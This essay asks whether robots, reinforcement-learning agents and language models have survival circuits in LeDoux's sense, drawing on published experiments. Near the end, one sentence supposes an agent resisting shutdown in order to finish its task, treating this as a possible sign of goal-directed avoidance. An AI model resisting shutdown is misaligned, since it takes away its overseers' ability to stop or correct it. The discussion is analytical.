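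However, LeDoux reserves the term "survival circuit" for neural arrangements, so bacteria protect themselves without one. Protection against danger therefore doesn't require a survival circuit, and the breaker might provide it without one.

LeDoux also describes survival circuits as integrative. The breaker integrates very little, since it measures one quantity and makes one movement. The rat's defence circuit combines information from several senses and affects much of the body and brain. If breakers, eye blinks and amygdala circuits all counted as survival circuits, they would have little in common except that they protect something.

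The distinction between a reflex and a survival circuit is worth keeping if it helps predict what else a component does. Knowing that a breaker cuts the power does not help predict anything about learning or motivation. A defender of the reflex criterion could answer that the difference is only one of degree and that the breaker is the simplest member of the group. Nobody can point to the moment in evolution when a protective response became a survival circuit, but a distinction can be useful even when the change is gradual. Children grow into adults without a sharp boundary, and doctors have good reason to treat the two differently.

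### A coordinated reaction to a specific trigger

A stricter criterion requires a detector for one kind of danger and a coordinated set of responses that the detector sets off. This is close to LeDoux's description of how circuits process information, in which a circuit detects whether one of its own triggers is present and, if so, starts suitable innate responses.

Requiring a coordinated set of responses excludes an ordinary circuit breaker, which makes only one response. But an electrician could connect the breaker to an alarm, a cooling fan and a switch that turns off non-essential equipment. The device would then have a specific trigger and coordinated responses, as a freezing rat does, although it would be no better at learning. It seems odd that a little extra wiring should make it a survival circuit.

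LeDoux allows a survival circuit's triggers to be either innate or learned, so a circuit that responded only to innate ones would still qualify. Requiring the circuit to acquire new triggers would exclude the elaborate breaker, but it would also add a condition to his account.

The reaction criterion also excludes too much if it demands an immediate response. Defence is a somewhat special case, because a threat often requires immediate action. A hungry rat, by contrast, cannot eat if there is no food in front of it. LeDoux says that in such cases an active circuit mainly changes how the brain processes information, so that the animal goes looking for what it needs. Even in defence the reaction depends on the situation, since freezing mostly occurs in confined spaces that the animal cannot escape. The criterion should therefore require only that the circuit can release a reaction under suitable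 conditions.

The rat with the damaged amygdala cannot freeze under any conditions. A defender can reply that its damaged circuit is still a circuit, just as a failing heart is still a heart. One advantage of defining things by the function they evolved to serve is that the definition still covers them when they fail to perform that function.

The reply works for the rat because normal rats freeze. Suppose an engineer builds a robot with the abilities the rat has left. Detecting a particular threat makes the robot more likely to use learned ways of avoiding harm, but it never had an innate reaction. The robot is undamaged, so the reply does not apply to it. The reaction criterion would then include the rat and exclude the robot, although both protect themselves in the same way. This is consistent, but it makes the classification depend heavily on history, when an engineer mainly wants to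 know how the component works now.

### Must the circuit also motivate and reinforce?

A still stricter criterion requires all three roles. The detection that releases the innate reaction must also make learned protective actions more likely and help the system learn new ones. The reaction itself does not have to have these effects. Freezing gets in the way of crossing the box, so the rat's motivation to cross must come from some other effect of the activity that makes it freeze.

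This test most closely matches LeDoux's full description of a mammal in danger. The elaborate circuit breaker fails it because an overload does not change what any part of the device learns, no matter how many switches the breaker operates.

But requiring that a survival circuit's activity can reinforce a new action excludes too much. LeDoux counts the circuits that control freezing in flies as survival circuits. An experiment that shows which neurons make a fly freeze does not show that their activity can also reinforce a new action, so under this criterion researchers could not yet call the fly's circuit a survival circuit based on freezing alone.

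The strictest criterion also makes the status of one part of the brain depend on the condition of another. In LeDoux's scheme, a stimulus becomes an incentive and a reinforcer through connections from the survival circuit to separate motivation and reinforcement systems. If an injury cut only those connections, the tone would still make the rat freeze and raise its stress hormones, and the amygdala would be unchanged. By this criterion, however, the rat would no longer have a working survival circuit.

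Motivation and reinforcement are better treated as marks of a complete mammalian defence system than as requirements for the circuit at its centre. A defender of these requirements could accept the result for the injured rat, because what a component does often depends on its connections, and a smoke detector cut off from its alarm no longer protects anyone. But freezing still gives the injured rat some protection.

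### Is learned avoidance enough?

The opposite approach ignores innate reactions and counts anything that learns to prevent harm as a survival circuit. It is attractive because it is based on function. If the purpose of a defence circuit is to keep the animal safe, it should not matter whether the animal freezes, and the rat that cannot freeze would easily qualify.

A young rat that freezes at the odour of a predator has a working defence circuit even if it has never learned to avoid anything. Learned avoidance therefore cannot be necessary for a survival circuit, and the criterion can at most describe one way of qualifying.

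It is not a good sufficient condition either, because the single-penalty agent passes. Suppose that a collision costs the delivery robot 10 points and a late delivery costs 1. The robot can take a narrow passage with a 10 per cent chance of a collision, or a detour that is certain to make it late. The expected penalty is the same for both:

0.1 × 10 = 1 × 1 = 1

The agent has no reason to prefer either route. If the penalty for lateness rises to 1.2, it takes the passage. For this agent, damage to its body and a missed deadline differ only in the numbers assigned to them.

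Animals also balance dangers against other needs, so the robot may have a survival circuit even though it makes this trade. But nothing in its description requires a part that deals with one kind of danger. It may have a single general system for learning which outcomes are bad.

Researchers have similarly argued over whether motivation and reinforcement in animals are general or specific. LeDoux reviews evidence for both. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but does not nourish them, and for electrical stimulation of certain brain areas, whose effect can add to that of natural rewards. These findings suggest a general mechanism that strengthens behaviour whatever the animal needs. But a signal for food makes a hungry rat press harder for food, a signal for water has less effect, and a signal for shock makes the rat press less. A purely general boost to behaviour would not produce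 these differences.

According to LeDoux, both kinds of mechanism are probably involved. A general system may strengthen the response, but the survival circuit gives the stimulus its value. On this view, the agent's penalty corresponds at best to the general system. The agent can use the value of a danger, but it need not have separate circuits that detect different dangers.

The agent's defender can reasonably reply that a training objective does not determine the mechanism that training produces. Natural selection also favours one overall result, successful reproduction, and it has produced separate circuits for feeding and defence. An agent trained on a single penalty might likewise develop a collision detector with its own set of responses. That would give it a much better claim to a survival circuit. But the claim would rest on the detector and what it controls, and an observer who saw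 only that the robot avoids collisions could not tell whether it had such a detector.

The overtrained rat's avoidance is protective, so the avoidance criterion counts the pathway that produces it. In *Exploring the four realms of existence*, an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2023), LeDoux calls habits automatic, like innate reactions. But this similarity does not make the system that stores habits a defence circuit, because he expects the same system to store habits learned for food.

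It is more natural to say that the rat's defence circuit helped establish the habit, which now runs without it. Similarly, a person can keep locking the door every night long after forgetting the burglary that prompted it.

### A cluster with no necessary layer

Each of these criteria requires every survival circuit to have a particular layer or combination of layers. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that many scientific kinds are not defined this way. An atom is gold if and only if it has 79 protons, but biological species have no such defining feature, so a tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger.

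Boyd called species and similar categories homeostatic property cluster kinds. Their members tend to share a group of properties because underlying causes keep them together, though imperfectly. No single property is necessary for membership, and different combinations can be enough. Scarantino uses this idea to explain how basic fear can be a real category although frightened people behave in very different ways. He does not apply it to survival circuits, and he warns that it would be too hasty to treat these as basic emotions under another name. But the idea suits survival circuits, since it is similarly difficult to explain how such varied circuits can form one category.

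A cluster for survival circuits might include six properties:

- a detector for one kind of danger or opportunity;
- an innate, coordinated reaction;
- the ability to acquire new triggers;
- an influence on learned actions;
- the ability to reinforce new actions;
- priority over other activities.

The rat that cannot freeze has at least most of these and qualifies without appeal to what normal rats do. The ordinary breaker has only one. The overtrained rat's remaining pathway produces a learned response to danger, but there is no reason to think it also gives new stimuli the power to trigger innate reactions or reinforces new ways of avoiding harm. The single-penalty agent could have almost any number of these, depending on what its training has produced.

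The obvious objection is that nobody has said how many of the six properties above are enough. Scarantino mentions a comparable rule from the psychologist Klaus Scherer, who divides emotions into five components and counts an episode as an emotion if at least three occur together. This allows 16 combinations, and two emotions might share only one component. If any three of the six properties were enough, two circuits might share none. One could have the detector, the reaction and the ability to acquire triggers, and the other could have only the remaining three.

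On Boyd's view, something must explain why the properties of a cluster kind occur together, so counting them is not enough. In the rat, the lateral amygdala is part of the explanation, since both freezing to the tone and learning to turn it off depend on that nucleus. A researcher who finds one of these in a new species of mammal therefore has some reason to expect the other.

An engineer can install the same properties separately. A robot may have a built-in retreat from obstacles whose sensor isn't connected to the part that learns. Someone who observed the retreat would be wrong to expect a warning of an obstacle could reinforce new behaviour. So the cluster may support good predictions about animals but poor ones about machines. It would be more useful for a machine in which one internal signal, such as "collision likely", triggered a reaction, raised the priority of learned escapes and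 affected what the machine learned.

This suggests modifying the cluster criterion. LeDoux's definition requires both detection and control, but the control can work through an innate reaction, learned action, or both. The case for calling a component a survival circuit is much stronger when the same detection has several of the three roles, because this distinguishes an integrative circuit from a switch.

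The modified criterion includes the circuit of the rat that cannot freeze, since that circuit still detects the threat and influences what the rat does and learns. It excludes the single-penalty agent unless training has produced a detector for a particular danger. It also excludes the overtrained rat's habit pathway, which belongs to a system that controls many kinds of repeated behaviour.

The elaborate breaker remains a borderline case. It has several outputs, but an overload acts only as a trigger, never as an incentive or reinforcer. The same might be true of some simple animal's freezing circuit, which LeDoux would probably still call a survival circuit because it evolved for defence. Someone who gives design the same weight as evolution will find it hard to exclude the breaker altogether. For most practical purposes, saying which roles and layers a component supports is more informative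 than insisting on a yes or no.

### Testing a component

An experimenter has to test layers separately to find out which ones a component supports, and this may not always be possible. Barrett and Finlay point to evolutionary robotics, in which researchers let computer programs for predators and prey evolve together, in simulation or in physical robots. The resulting behaviour depends on the agent's body, control system and surroundings together. Barrett and Finlay conclude that even someone who knew everything about the individual parts could tell little about the behaviour that emerges from them.

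If that were always true, no test of a component could succeed. But lesions in rats affect freezing and avoidance differently, so at least some parts contribute more to one than to the other. The objection is better treated as a warning against generalising from one setting. A component that controls a robot's retreat in an empty corridor may have a different effect in a crowded one, so the experimenter should repeat each test in more than one setting.

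To test for a reflex, the experimenter varies the strength of a threat and measures how quickly and strongly the system responds. A fast response with a fixed pattern that grows with the threat suggests a reflex. This is only a rough guide, because innate flight can also grow with the threat, and a reflex can be all-or-nothing, as in a simple breaker.

**Defensive reaction.** To test for this layer, the experimenter pairs a neutral signal with the harm and then presents the signal alone. Suppose a robot already responds to a collision by stopping, drawing in its arm and sending an alert. If a flashing light produces all three responses after the pairing, without the robot having practised them with the light, the light has become a trigger for an existing set. If the robot has to learn each response to the light separately, the responses do not form a set. As in the rat experiments, a second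 robot should get the same lights and collisions, but unpaired.

To test whether the robot can learn a new action, the designers let it turn the light off by doing something it has never done for protection, such as pressing a panel. Pressing must not change the number of collisions, so that only the end of the warning can reinforce it. The designers must also not have rewarded the robot directly for turning off lights. If the robot learns to press only after the light has predicted collisions, it passes the test for reinforcement. This doesn't show whether pressing is goal-directed.

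Devaluation can distinguish a habit from a goal-directed action. The experimenter fits a soft bumper that makes collisions harmless, lets the robot learn this somewhere it cannot make the avoidance response, and then tests it in the original setting without further collisions. As with rats, persistent avoidance suggests a habit only if the devaluation worked, so the experimenter first has to check that the robot's estimate of the harm has changed.

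All four tests measure the behaviour of the whole system. Only selective ablation, in which one component is disabled and the rest are left alone, can connect the results to that component. Suppose that a robot avoids 95 per cent of collisions and 95 per cent of episodes of overheating. If disabling the component lowers the figure for collisions to 40 per cent and the figure for overheating only to 94 per cent, the component deals specifically with collisions. If both fall to 60 per cent, it probably supports something more general, such as attention or movement. The experimenter should then repeat the earlier tests with the component disabled, since the robot may lose its innate reaction and keep its learned avoidance, or the other way round.

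A lack of effect after a component is lost is harder to interpret. Barrett and Finlay stress that in living things different structures can often do the same job, which makes behaviour robust to damage. A machine with a back-up may therefore keep avoiding collisions after it loses the component that normally prevents them. Recording the component's activity in the intact machine, or switching it on when there is no threat, can help show whether it normally plays a part.

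| Layer or question | Test | Result that supports it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Vary the strength of the threat | A fast response of one fixed pattern grows with the threat | Innate flight can also grow with the threat, and some protective devices respond all or none |
| Defensive reaction | Pair a neutral signal with harm, then present it alone | The signal releases an existing set of responses | Harm may make the system respond to any signal |
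| Learning a new protective action | Let a new response end the warning signal without changing the harm | The system learns the response only if the signal has predicted harm | The designers may have rewarded ending the signal |
| Habit or goal-directed action | Make the harm harmless, then test without feedback | A goal-directed response weakens and a habit persists | The system may not have registered the change |
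| Whether the component supports a layer | Disable only that component and repeat the other tests | The system loses that layer of protection against one danger and keeps its other abilities | A back-up may hide the loss, or the damage may be general |

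## Which layers do existing artificial systems have?

Engineers have given machines some of the defences that a rat has. Some robots pull away from damaging contact, and some learning agents have a separate signal for danger. Few of the designers were trying to build a survival circuit, and they mostly measured what mattered to them, such as the force of a collision or the score in a game. Their results still show a good deal about which layers each system has and where further tests would help.

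### Robot arms that pull away

An industrial robot arm covered with AIRSKIN, a commercial pressure-sensitive skin, stops when it hits something. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a more elaborate system, Kuehn and Haddadin's 2017 artificial nervous system for robots. Its artificial neurons turned collision data into pulses, and the severity of the "pain" determined which reflex the robot used.

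Babayeva and colleagues put ten AIRSKIN pads on a six-jointed robot arm and converted the pressure of each touch into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. Below 6 hectopascals the gain is 0 and the arm does not react. The gain then rises smoothly to 0.35 at 12 hectopascals and to 1 at 20. The 0.35 comes from an experiment in which people's elbows bent by about 2.3 degrees after a moderately painful stimulus and 6.5 degrees after a stronger one.

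They then compared three ways of withdrawing. The first bent four joints by the same amount, wherever and however hard someone touched the arm. The second imitated the human reflex, so the place of contact determined which joints moved, and they moved further when the gain was higher. In the third, the touched pad moved directly away from the contact for half a second, faster when the gain was higher. Each time, the robot paused its task, withdrew, returned to its previous position and resumed the task.

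The two graded withdrawals fit the usual description of a reflex, since their strength follows the strength of the stimulus, while the fixed one is all-or-none. The other graded withdrawal always moved the touched pad away, but in some postures the fixed and human-like withdrawals could move it towards whatever had touched it, which is a serious fault in a protective response.

Fifteen people touched the arm and rated it. Most votes for the safest-feeling reaction went to the fixed withdrawal, which got seven more than the next best, apparently because people could predict it. The withdrawal that always moved the pad away was rated the most appropriate reaction, but only by one vote. These ratings reflect people's impressions, and the experiment did not measure how much damage each reflex prevented.

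The arm has no defences beyond the reflex. It responds to the tenth touch as it did to the first, and then returns to the place where someone touched it. A rat shocked in one compartment, by contrast, becomes wary of that compartment.

Newer robot skins do more of the processing themselves. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) announced an electronic skin with pain detection that triggers reflex-like protection. According to TechSpot, the skin encodes pressure mainly in the rate of its pulses, as nerve cells do, and pressure above a set threshold triggers movement without a central controller. In testing, an arm covered with the skin recoiled. The skin can also register an injury, because each sensor sends a regular pulse to confirm that it works, and the system marks an area as damaged or disconnected if the pulses stop.

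The University of Glasgow's *E-skin that can feel pain could create new generation of touch-sensitive robots* describes a skin that learns in its own hardware, though its developers say that no pain as we know it is involved. Such a skin could go beyond a reflex by learning to withdraw from a light touch that regularly came before a damaging one. A test of this would need an unpaired control, because a skin that had merely become more sensitive would also respond to light touches.

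### A humanoid that keeps its balance

A robot arm bolted to a table can stop its task while it withdraws, but a walking robot that did this would fall over. A humanoid usually relies on a learned controller, or policy, that coordinates its whole body. A policy that updates 50 times a second may take up to 20 milliseconds to register a touch, and the force of a collision first peaks within a few tens of milliseconds. The policy also corrects any departure from the intended movement, so it tends to counteract a protective withdrawal.

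*ReflexArc* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave a humanoid robot a separate reflex pathway. Patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet each contain 128 pressure sensors and send readings 300 times a second. A real contact activates a compact group of neighbouring sensors, whereas vibration from the robot's own movement is spread out. This difference lets the system locate a contact within 5 milliseconds. A second program then takes less than 4 milliseconds to find a pose that moves the struck point away without making the robot fall. The command reaches the motors within 10 milliseconds of the contact, which is close to the speed of a rat's startle.

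To test whether speed matters, the researchers had the robot swing its arm down onto a box, then repeated this with the reflex delayed by 20 milliseconds. The first peak of force was 14.25 newtons with the fast reflex and 21.64 with the delayed one. The impulse, which adds up the force over the whole contact, was less than half as large with the fast reflex (0.1225 newton-seconds against 0.2632). Because only the delay differed, this is good evidence that a reflex should bypass the policy.

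Having the reflex bypass the policy was not enough, because both control the same joints. To keep the policy from counteracting the reflex, Wang and colleagues subtract the withdrawal from the joint positions that the policy receives and add it back to the policy's commands. They also train the policy to act as it would have without the reflex. When they removed these measures, the policy worked against the withdrawal, which shrank from about 11 to 7 centimetres, and the impulse over the first tenth of a second grew by 23 per cent. The robot still moved about as far away afterwards, so checking only whether it reached a safe distance would not have revealed the loss of protection.

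Here the learned action interfered with the innate response, unlike in rats that avoid poorly, whose innate freezing interferes with the learned action. The rat's infralimbic cortex appears to handle this conflict by restraining the freezing. The engineers instead protected the reflex and gave the policy no information about it.

The robot also retreats for several seconds after the withdrawal, using steps modelled on recordings of people moving away. Without training for this stage, it hit the same obstacle again in 88 per cent of trials. Even the complete system did so in 59 per cent, so the retreat is unreliable. When a foot strikes a step, the robot can instead pull the foot back and climb, without using vision. It does not choose between retreating and climbing, because the researchers trained the forward movement separately for those tasks.

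The withdrawal is as fast as a reflex, but it involves the whole body and takes a different form for each point of contact. Together with the retreat, it comes close to a defensive reaction, if responses acquired in training count as innate. But it would fail the conditioning test. A light that always came before a collision could not trigger the withdrawal, because only the pressure patches can.

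### Learned predictions and fixed responses

For the light to trigger the withdrawal, the robot would need to learn that the light predicts a collision, and that prediction would have to control the response. Researchers had achieved the first part by 2011, when *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* described a robot that learned to predict its own sensor signals over several spans of time. Such a prediction does not produce a response by itself. *Making Meaning* (2019) cites 2014 work by Modayil and Sutton as one of the successes in using such predictions for control.

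Suppose a robot stops and folds its arm whenever it predicts a more than 50% chance of a collision in the next second. Once it has learned that a light comes before collisions, the light alone can raise the predicted chance above 50% and trigger the whole response. Like other Pavlovian responses, this one would persist even if folding the arm made collisions more likely.

Babayeva and colleagues mention a later model by Feng and Zeng, a network of artificial neurons that represents both actual and anticipated injury. Feng and Zeng tested it on two tasks with real robots in 2022. Representing anticipated injury is the more interesting ability, since it could let a robot protect itself before it is damaged.

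*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) combines more layers. A Pavlovian module learns which surroundings predict good or bad outcomes and biases the agent towards approach or avoidance. It can also make the agent act more or less vigorously. An instrumental module stores the values of actions and produces habits, and a third module learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating what would follow. How much the agent relies on each learning module depends partly on the size of that module's recent prediction errors. Mahajan and colleagues similarly used prediction errors to set the strength of their agents' Pavlovian bias.

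This agent's design includes every layer that LeDoux and Daw distinguish except the reflex and conscious deliberation. But a module's name is poor evidence of what it does after training. For example, the planner might end up controlling nearly all of the agent's behaviour. An experimenter could use devaluation to test whether the agent still swerves from obstacles that its planner predicts are harmless. If it does, switching off the Pavlovian and habit modules in turn would show which of them is responsible.

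A learning model can also include a quantity called fear that doesn't affect what the agent does. In the simulations of *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (2018), fear is an anticipated prediction error that grows as the agent gets closer to a cliff. This agrees with the idea that defence depends on the imminence of a threat. To count as part of a survival circuit, fear would also have to change the agent's behaviour.

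### Agents with a fear signal

In the worked example with action values, the agent remembered that staying was bad for as long as it kept crossing. An agent that uses a neural network may forget, because the network uses the same connections for many situations, and what it learns about safe places can overwrite what it learned about dangerous ones. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) showed this with a deep Q-network, a standard agent that learns action values from a store of past experience. Once the agent avoids a disaster well, examples of it disappear from the store. The agent then forgets the danger, goes back, suffers the disaster and learns to avoid it again.

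In the simplest example, a player on a hill earns more points higher up but falls off if she goes too far. The right policy is obvious, and the agent controlling her soon learns it. With further training, though, the agent comes to move her uphill all the time, and she falls.

Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a disaster will follow within a set number of moves. Half of its training examples always come from a separate store of the moments before each disaster, so it doesn't forget them. The agent multiplies the estimated probability by a "fear factor" and subtracts the result from the value it is learning. For instance, if the fear factor is 0.5 and the estimated probability is 0.8, the value falls by 0.4.

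On the hill, every agent with a fear model stopped falling within 14 attempts. But the warning has to come early enough. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a fear model that covered only the last five moves before a fall was sometimes useless, because by then no move could keep the pole up. Covering the last 20 moves worked much better.

The results were more mixed in three Atari games, where each lost life counted as a disaster. The fear model raised the score in all three. It also reduced disasters in Asteroids but made little difference to them in Seaquest, where the agent may have kept dying as often in exchange for more points. In Freeway, the agent with the fear model learned to play, while the ordinary agent scored nothing in the time allowed.

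The researchers also proved a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of fear. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, the fear model is accurate, and the best policy is near danger for at most a fraction ε of the time, then the agent loses at most the fear factor times ε per step. With a fear factor of 0.5 and 1 per cent of the time near danger, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The hill task used a fear factor of 40, which raises the limit to 0.4 at the same 1 per cent, so the guarantee is much weaker there.

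It is less clear how much better the fear model is than a large penalty for falling. Lipton and colleagues plausibly argue that a penalty fails because the agent forgets it along with the disaster. But they describe comparing the fear model only with the ordinary agent and with one that replays disasters more often.

The fear model is a separate danger detector, but it has only one of the three roles that the tone has for a rat. It affects what the agent learns, but it triggers no fixed response, and the agent chooses its moves using only its action values. Disabling the fear model in a fully trained agent would therefore change nothing at first, much as some overtrained rats keep avoiding shock after losing the amygdala. If training continued, the old mistakes would probably return. The agent should also fail a devaluation test, since it stores how bad an action has been but not the disaster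 that the action led to.

Both agents in these experiments have to experience a disaster before they can learn to avoid it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this requirement for dangers that kill the agent without first giving it a penalty as a warning. They showed the agent a few image sequences of dangerous behaviour. A network with a memory compared the agent's recent experience with these examples, and the closer the match, the stronger the negative reward. In a simulated environment called Sidewalk, the agent learned to avoid the fatal states. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviour that Sanchez and colleagues compare to anxiety disorders.

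The agent thus doesn't need to deliberate to avoid a harm it has never suffered, although LeDoux and Daw associate such avoidance with deliberation. It recognises a resemblance to an example and receives a penalty, so the process is closer to learning about a new threat by watching others. An agent that deliberated could also avoid a fatal route that resembled none of the examples, if it knew where the route led.

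### Separate punishment or a single penalty?

A more thorough way to separate rewards from punishments is to keep a set of values for each. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) builds on MaxPain, an algorithm that Elfwing and Seymour published in 2017. One part of the agent learns which actions lead to reward, and another learns which would lead to the most pain, so that the agent can avoid them.

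Suppose one route has an expected reward of 5 and an expected punishment of 2, and another has an expected reward of 3 and no punishment. An agent that tracks only the total values both routes at 3, while one that tracks reward and punishment separately can distinguish the routes and give punishment more weight when caution matters more.

In earlier versions, the two parts learned separately and were combined only when the agent chose an action. Wang and Uchibe let them influence each other during learning, by drawing the reward-seeking part towards actions that the pain-avoiding part prefers. They tested this in three mazes on a simulated wheeled robot, which earned 5 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.5 for each collision. They compared it with an earlier reward-and-punishment agent and with two agents that had only a single total. Each result is an average of five runs.

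The ordinary deep Q-network took the longest paths and collided most, especially in the hardest maze. The earlier agent with separate punishment values reduced its collisions quickly, but its collision rate varied a lot in the hardest maze. The new version learned a little more slowly but was steadier, and its path lengths were competitive.

The other single-total agent weakens the case for a separate punishment signal. It averaged over the possible next actions instead of assuming the best one, and this alone made it much safer than the ordinary network. Caution can therefore come from how an agent combines its values as well as from a separate system for harm. Wang and Uchibe also tuned their new agent on these tasks but took the other agents' settings from earlier studies, which may have given the new agent an advantage.

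*ROSARL* (2023) keeps the single total and tries to find a large enough penalty for danger. In one of its tasks, an agent loses 0.1 points per step, gains 1 for reaching a goal, and must not step into lava. Suppose the goal is 20 steps away and the lava is one step away. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 2 = −1, while stepping into the lava ends the episode at −0.1 if there is no extra penalty. The agent scores higher by reaching the goal only if the extra penalty exceeds 0.9. ROSARL's agent estimates a large enough penalty as it learns, and applies it whenever it reaches the lava. Such an agent can learn to avoid danger without any component that resembles a defence circuit.

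A punishment channel isn't automatically a defence circuit either. In the mazes the only harm was collision, so nobody could tell whether the channel represented collisions or harm in general. A second harm, such as overheating, would go into the same channel by design, and only selective ablation could show whether training had separated overheating from collision.

The danger signals in these systems differ in what they affect:

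| System | Triggers a fixed response | Affects the choice of learned actions | Affects what the system learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-covered arm (Babayeva and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| Humanoid (Wang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, by starting a trained retreat | During training only, through rewards the designers wrote |
| Fear model (Lipton and colleagues) | No | No | Yes |
| Separate punishment values (Wang and Uchibe) | No | Yes | Yes |
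| Single learned penalty (*ROSARL*) | No | Only as part of a total | Yes |

The humanoid comes closest to having all three effects, but it cannot learn to anticipate a collision from anything other than touch. The fear model can anticipate danger but has no response to trigger. An engineer could combine them by giving the humanoid a network that predicts collisions from its camera. That one prediction would start the withdrawal, give retreat priority over the task, and penalise whatever led to the danger. The combined system would have a much better claim to having a survival circuit than any system in the table.

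### Language models and stipulated pain

A large language model learns to predict text and then to answer as a helpful assistant. It has no body to damage, so Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, told models that a choice would hurt. The models had to pick 1, 2 or 3 and would receive that many points. Their stated goal was to get as many points as possible, but choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", which the researchers rated from 1 to 10 or described in words from "extremely mild" to "excruciating". They ran each version 50 times on nine models. When pain wasn't mentioned, all nine chose 3 every time.

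On the numerical scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the pain was mild and switched away from 3 once the pain passed a threshold. Each extra point of pain multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of choosing 3 by 0.06, so a 50 per cent chance of choosing 3 would fall to about 6 per cent at the next point. GPT-4o's odds fell to a fifth with each point, so the same 50 per cent chance would fall to about 17 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was.

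The choices that shifted with the stated pain look like goal-directed avoidance. They depended on an outcome and how bad it was, and they changed as soon as the description changed, without relearning. Researchers look for the same immediate change when they tell people in an avoidance experiment that a harm has become weaker. The models that avoided even mild pain could be giving an elicited response, in which the word "pain" is enough to rule out an option. They could also be pursuing a goal and treating all pain as worse than losing a point. The lowest pain rating in the experiment was 1. Adding a rating of 0 would help separate these explanations, because a model that still avoided option 3 would be responding to the word.

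Nothing here resembles a reflex or a defensive reaction. The experiment also doesn't test for readiness, because each run was a single choice. A test for readiness would threaten the model early in a longer task and then withdraw the threat. If the model kept neglecting the task to protect itself, something would have to be maintaining that priority.

Some models' choices tracked the severity of the pain poorly. Claude 3 Opus chose 2 whenever it played, but it refused to play in 14 per cent of runs when the pain was "very intense", 78 per cent when it was "extremely intense" and only 8 per cent when it was "excruciating". Command R+ went back to choosing 3 for "excruciating" pain. An animal that minded the pain itself should not mind it less when it is at its worst. These models seem to have reacted to particular words, perhaps because of how those words occur in their training text. The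 nine models are now old, so the results may not hold for their successors.

### Steering an emotion inside a model

Recent research studies models' internal activity as well as their answers. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) distinguishes emotion prompting, in which the experimenter puts emotional language in the text, from emotion steering, in which the experimenter changes the network's internal activity directly. *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) cites work in which emotionally charged descriptions led models to punish norm violators more harshly. But unlike steering, prompting changes the words and therefore the information that the model has, so it is hard to say that an emotional state caused the difference.

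*FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers an image-and-text model towards fear and asks it to judge hazards. It reports a shift in the model's decision criterion, which is how much evidence the model needs before it calls something dangerous. This differs from a change in how well the model can tell dangerous scenes from safe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model flags 70 per cent of dangerous scenes and 20 per cent of safe ones before steering, then 85 per cent and 37 per cent after. It catches more of the dangers only by raising more false alarms, and on the standard calculation its ability to tell the two kinds of scene apart is unchanged.

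People show something similar. *FearCaut-Qwen* cites a meta-analysis in which fear was associated with fewer risky decisions and higher estimates of risk. A shift in criterion is also closer to action readiness than anything in the points game, because it changes how the model deals with a class of situations without determining what it does in any one of them.

In the steering experiment, though, the researcher sets the level of fear, whereas in an animal a detected threat does. To show that a model has anything like a defence circuit, researchers would need to find that threatening input activates the same internal pattern without their intervention, and that blocking the pattern makes the model less cautious without changing unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. Even if they found both, it would still be unclear what the model is defending, since a photographed scene that is hazardous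 for the person in it poses no danger to the model.

### Refusing a request and leaving a conversation

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and some systems can end a conversation with an abusive user. A trained refusal is a learned response, and like a habit, it can occur even when it doesn't serve its purpose. A model that refused to explain how to kill a frozen computer program would be responding to the word "kill", since the outcome is harmless. If it instead worked out what the user wanted and helped, it would be acting on the expected outcome. In either case, refusal mainly protects other people, whereas a survival circuit protects the system that contains it.

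Ending an abusive conversation looks more like self-protection, since it stops the model's exposure to the abuse. But it may be a learned response to a trigger, if a developer trained the model to leave after certain kinds of message. An experimenter could test this by convincing the model that the abuse was a script that a moderator needed it to read. A model that left anyway would probably be reacting to the words. If a model that could not leave tried other ways to stop the abuse, such as changing the subject or answering more briefly, that would be a sign of readiness.

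An agent that resisted shutdown so that it could finish its task might be showing goal-directed avoidance without having any of the lower layers.

### The objection that models reproduce human text

Human writing is full of people who avoid pain, become cautious when afraid and walk away from insults. A model that has learned to continue such writing could do the same without any mechanism for protecting itself. Keeling and colleagues note that mimicry or role-play competes with sentience as an explanation for any pattern of language that suggests experience, which is partly why they chose trade-offs over self-reports. But a model could also learn trade-offs from human text, since most people would write that three points are worth a pinch but not agony. Keeling and colleagues conclude only that some models may represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate.

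An experimenter could address the objection by using an unfamiliar signal instead of familiar words. The signal would regularly precede a real loss to the agent, such as the deletion of its notes in the middle of a task, and the experimenter would test whether the agent learned to act on the signal. Human text would then help the agent less, although it could still work out what to do from what it knows about losing notes.

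Whether a mechanism in a language model is a survival circuit depends mainly on why it is there, and not much on whether the model feels anything. Imitation could in principle produce a working mechanism. But a defence circuit in an animal exists because it protected the animal's ancestors. If a language model has a pattern for fear because it helped to predict what frightened people write, the pattern isn't there because it protected the model, even if it happens to make the model cautious. Later training could give the same pattern a protective function. This would happen if developers trained the model as an agent on long tasks in which damage to its own files or tools made it fail, and the pattern came to prevent that damage.
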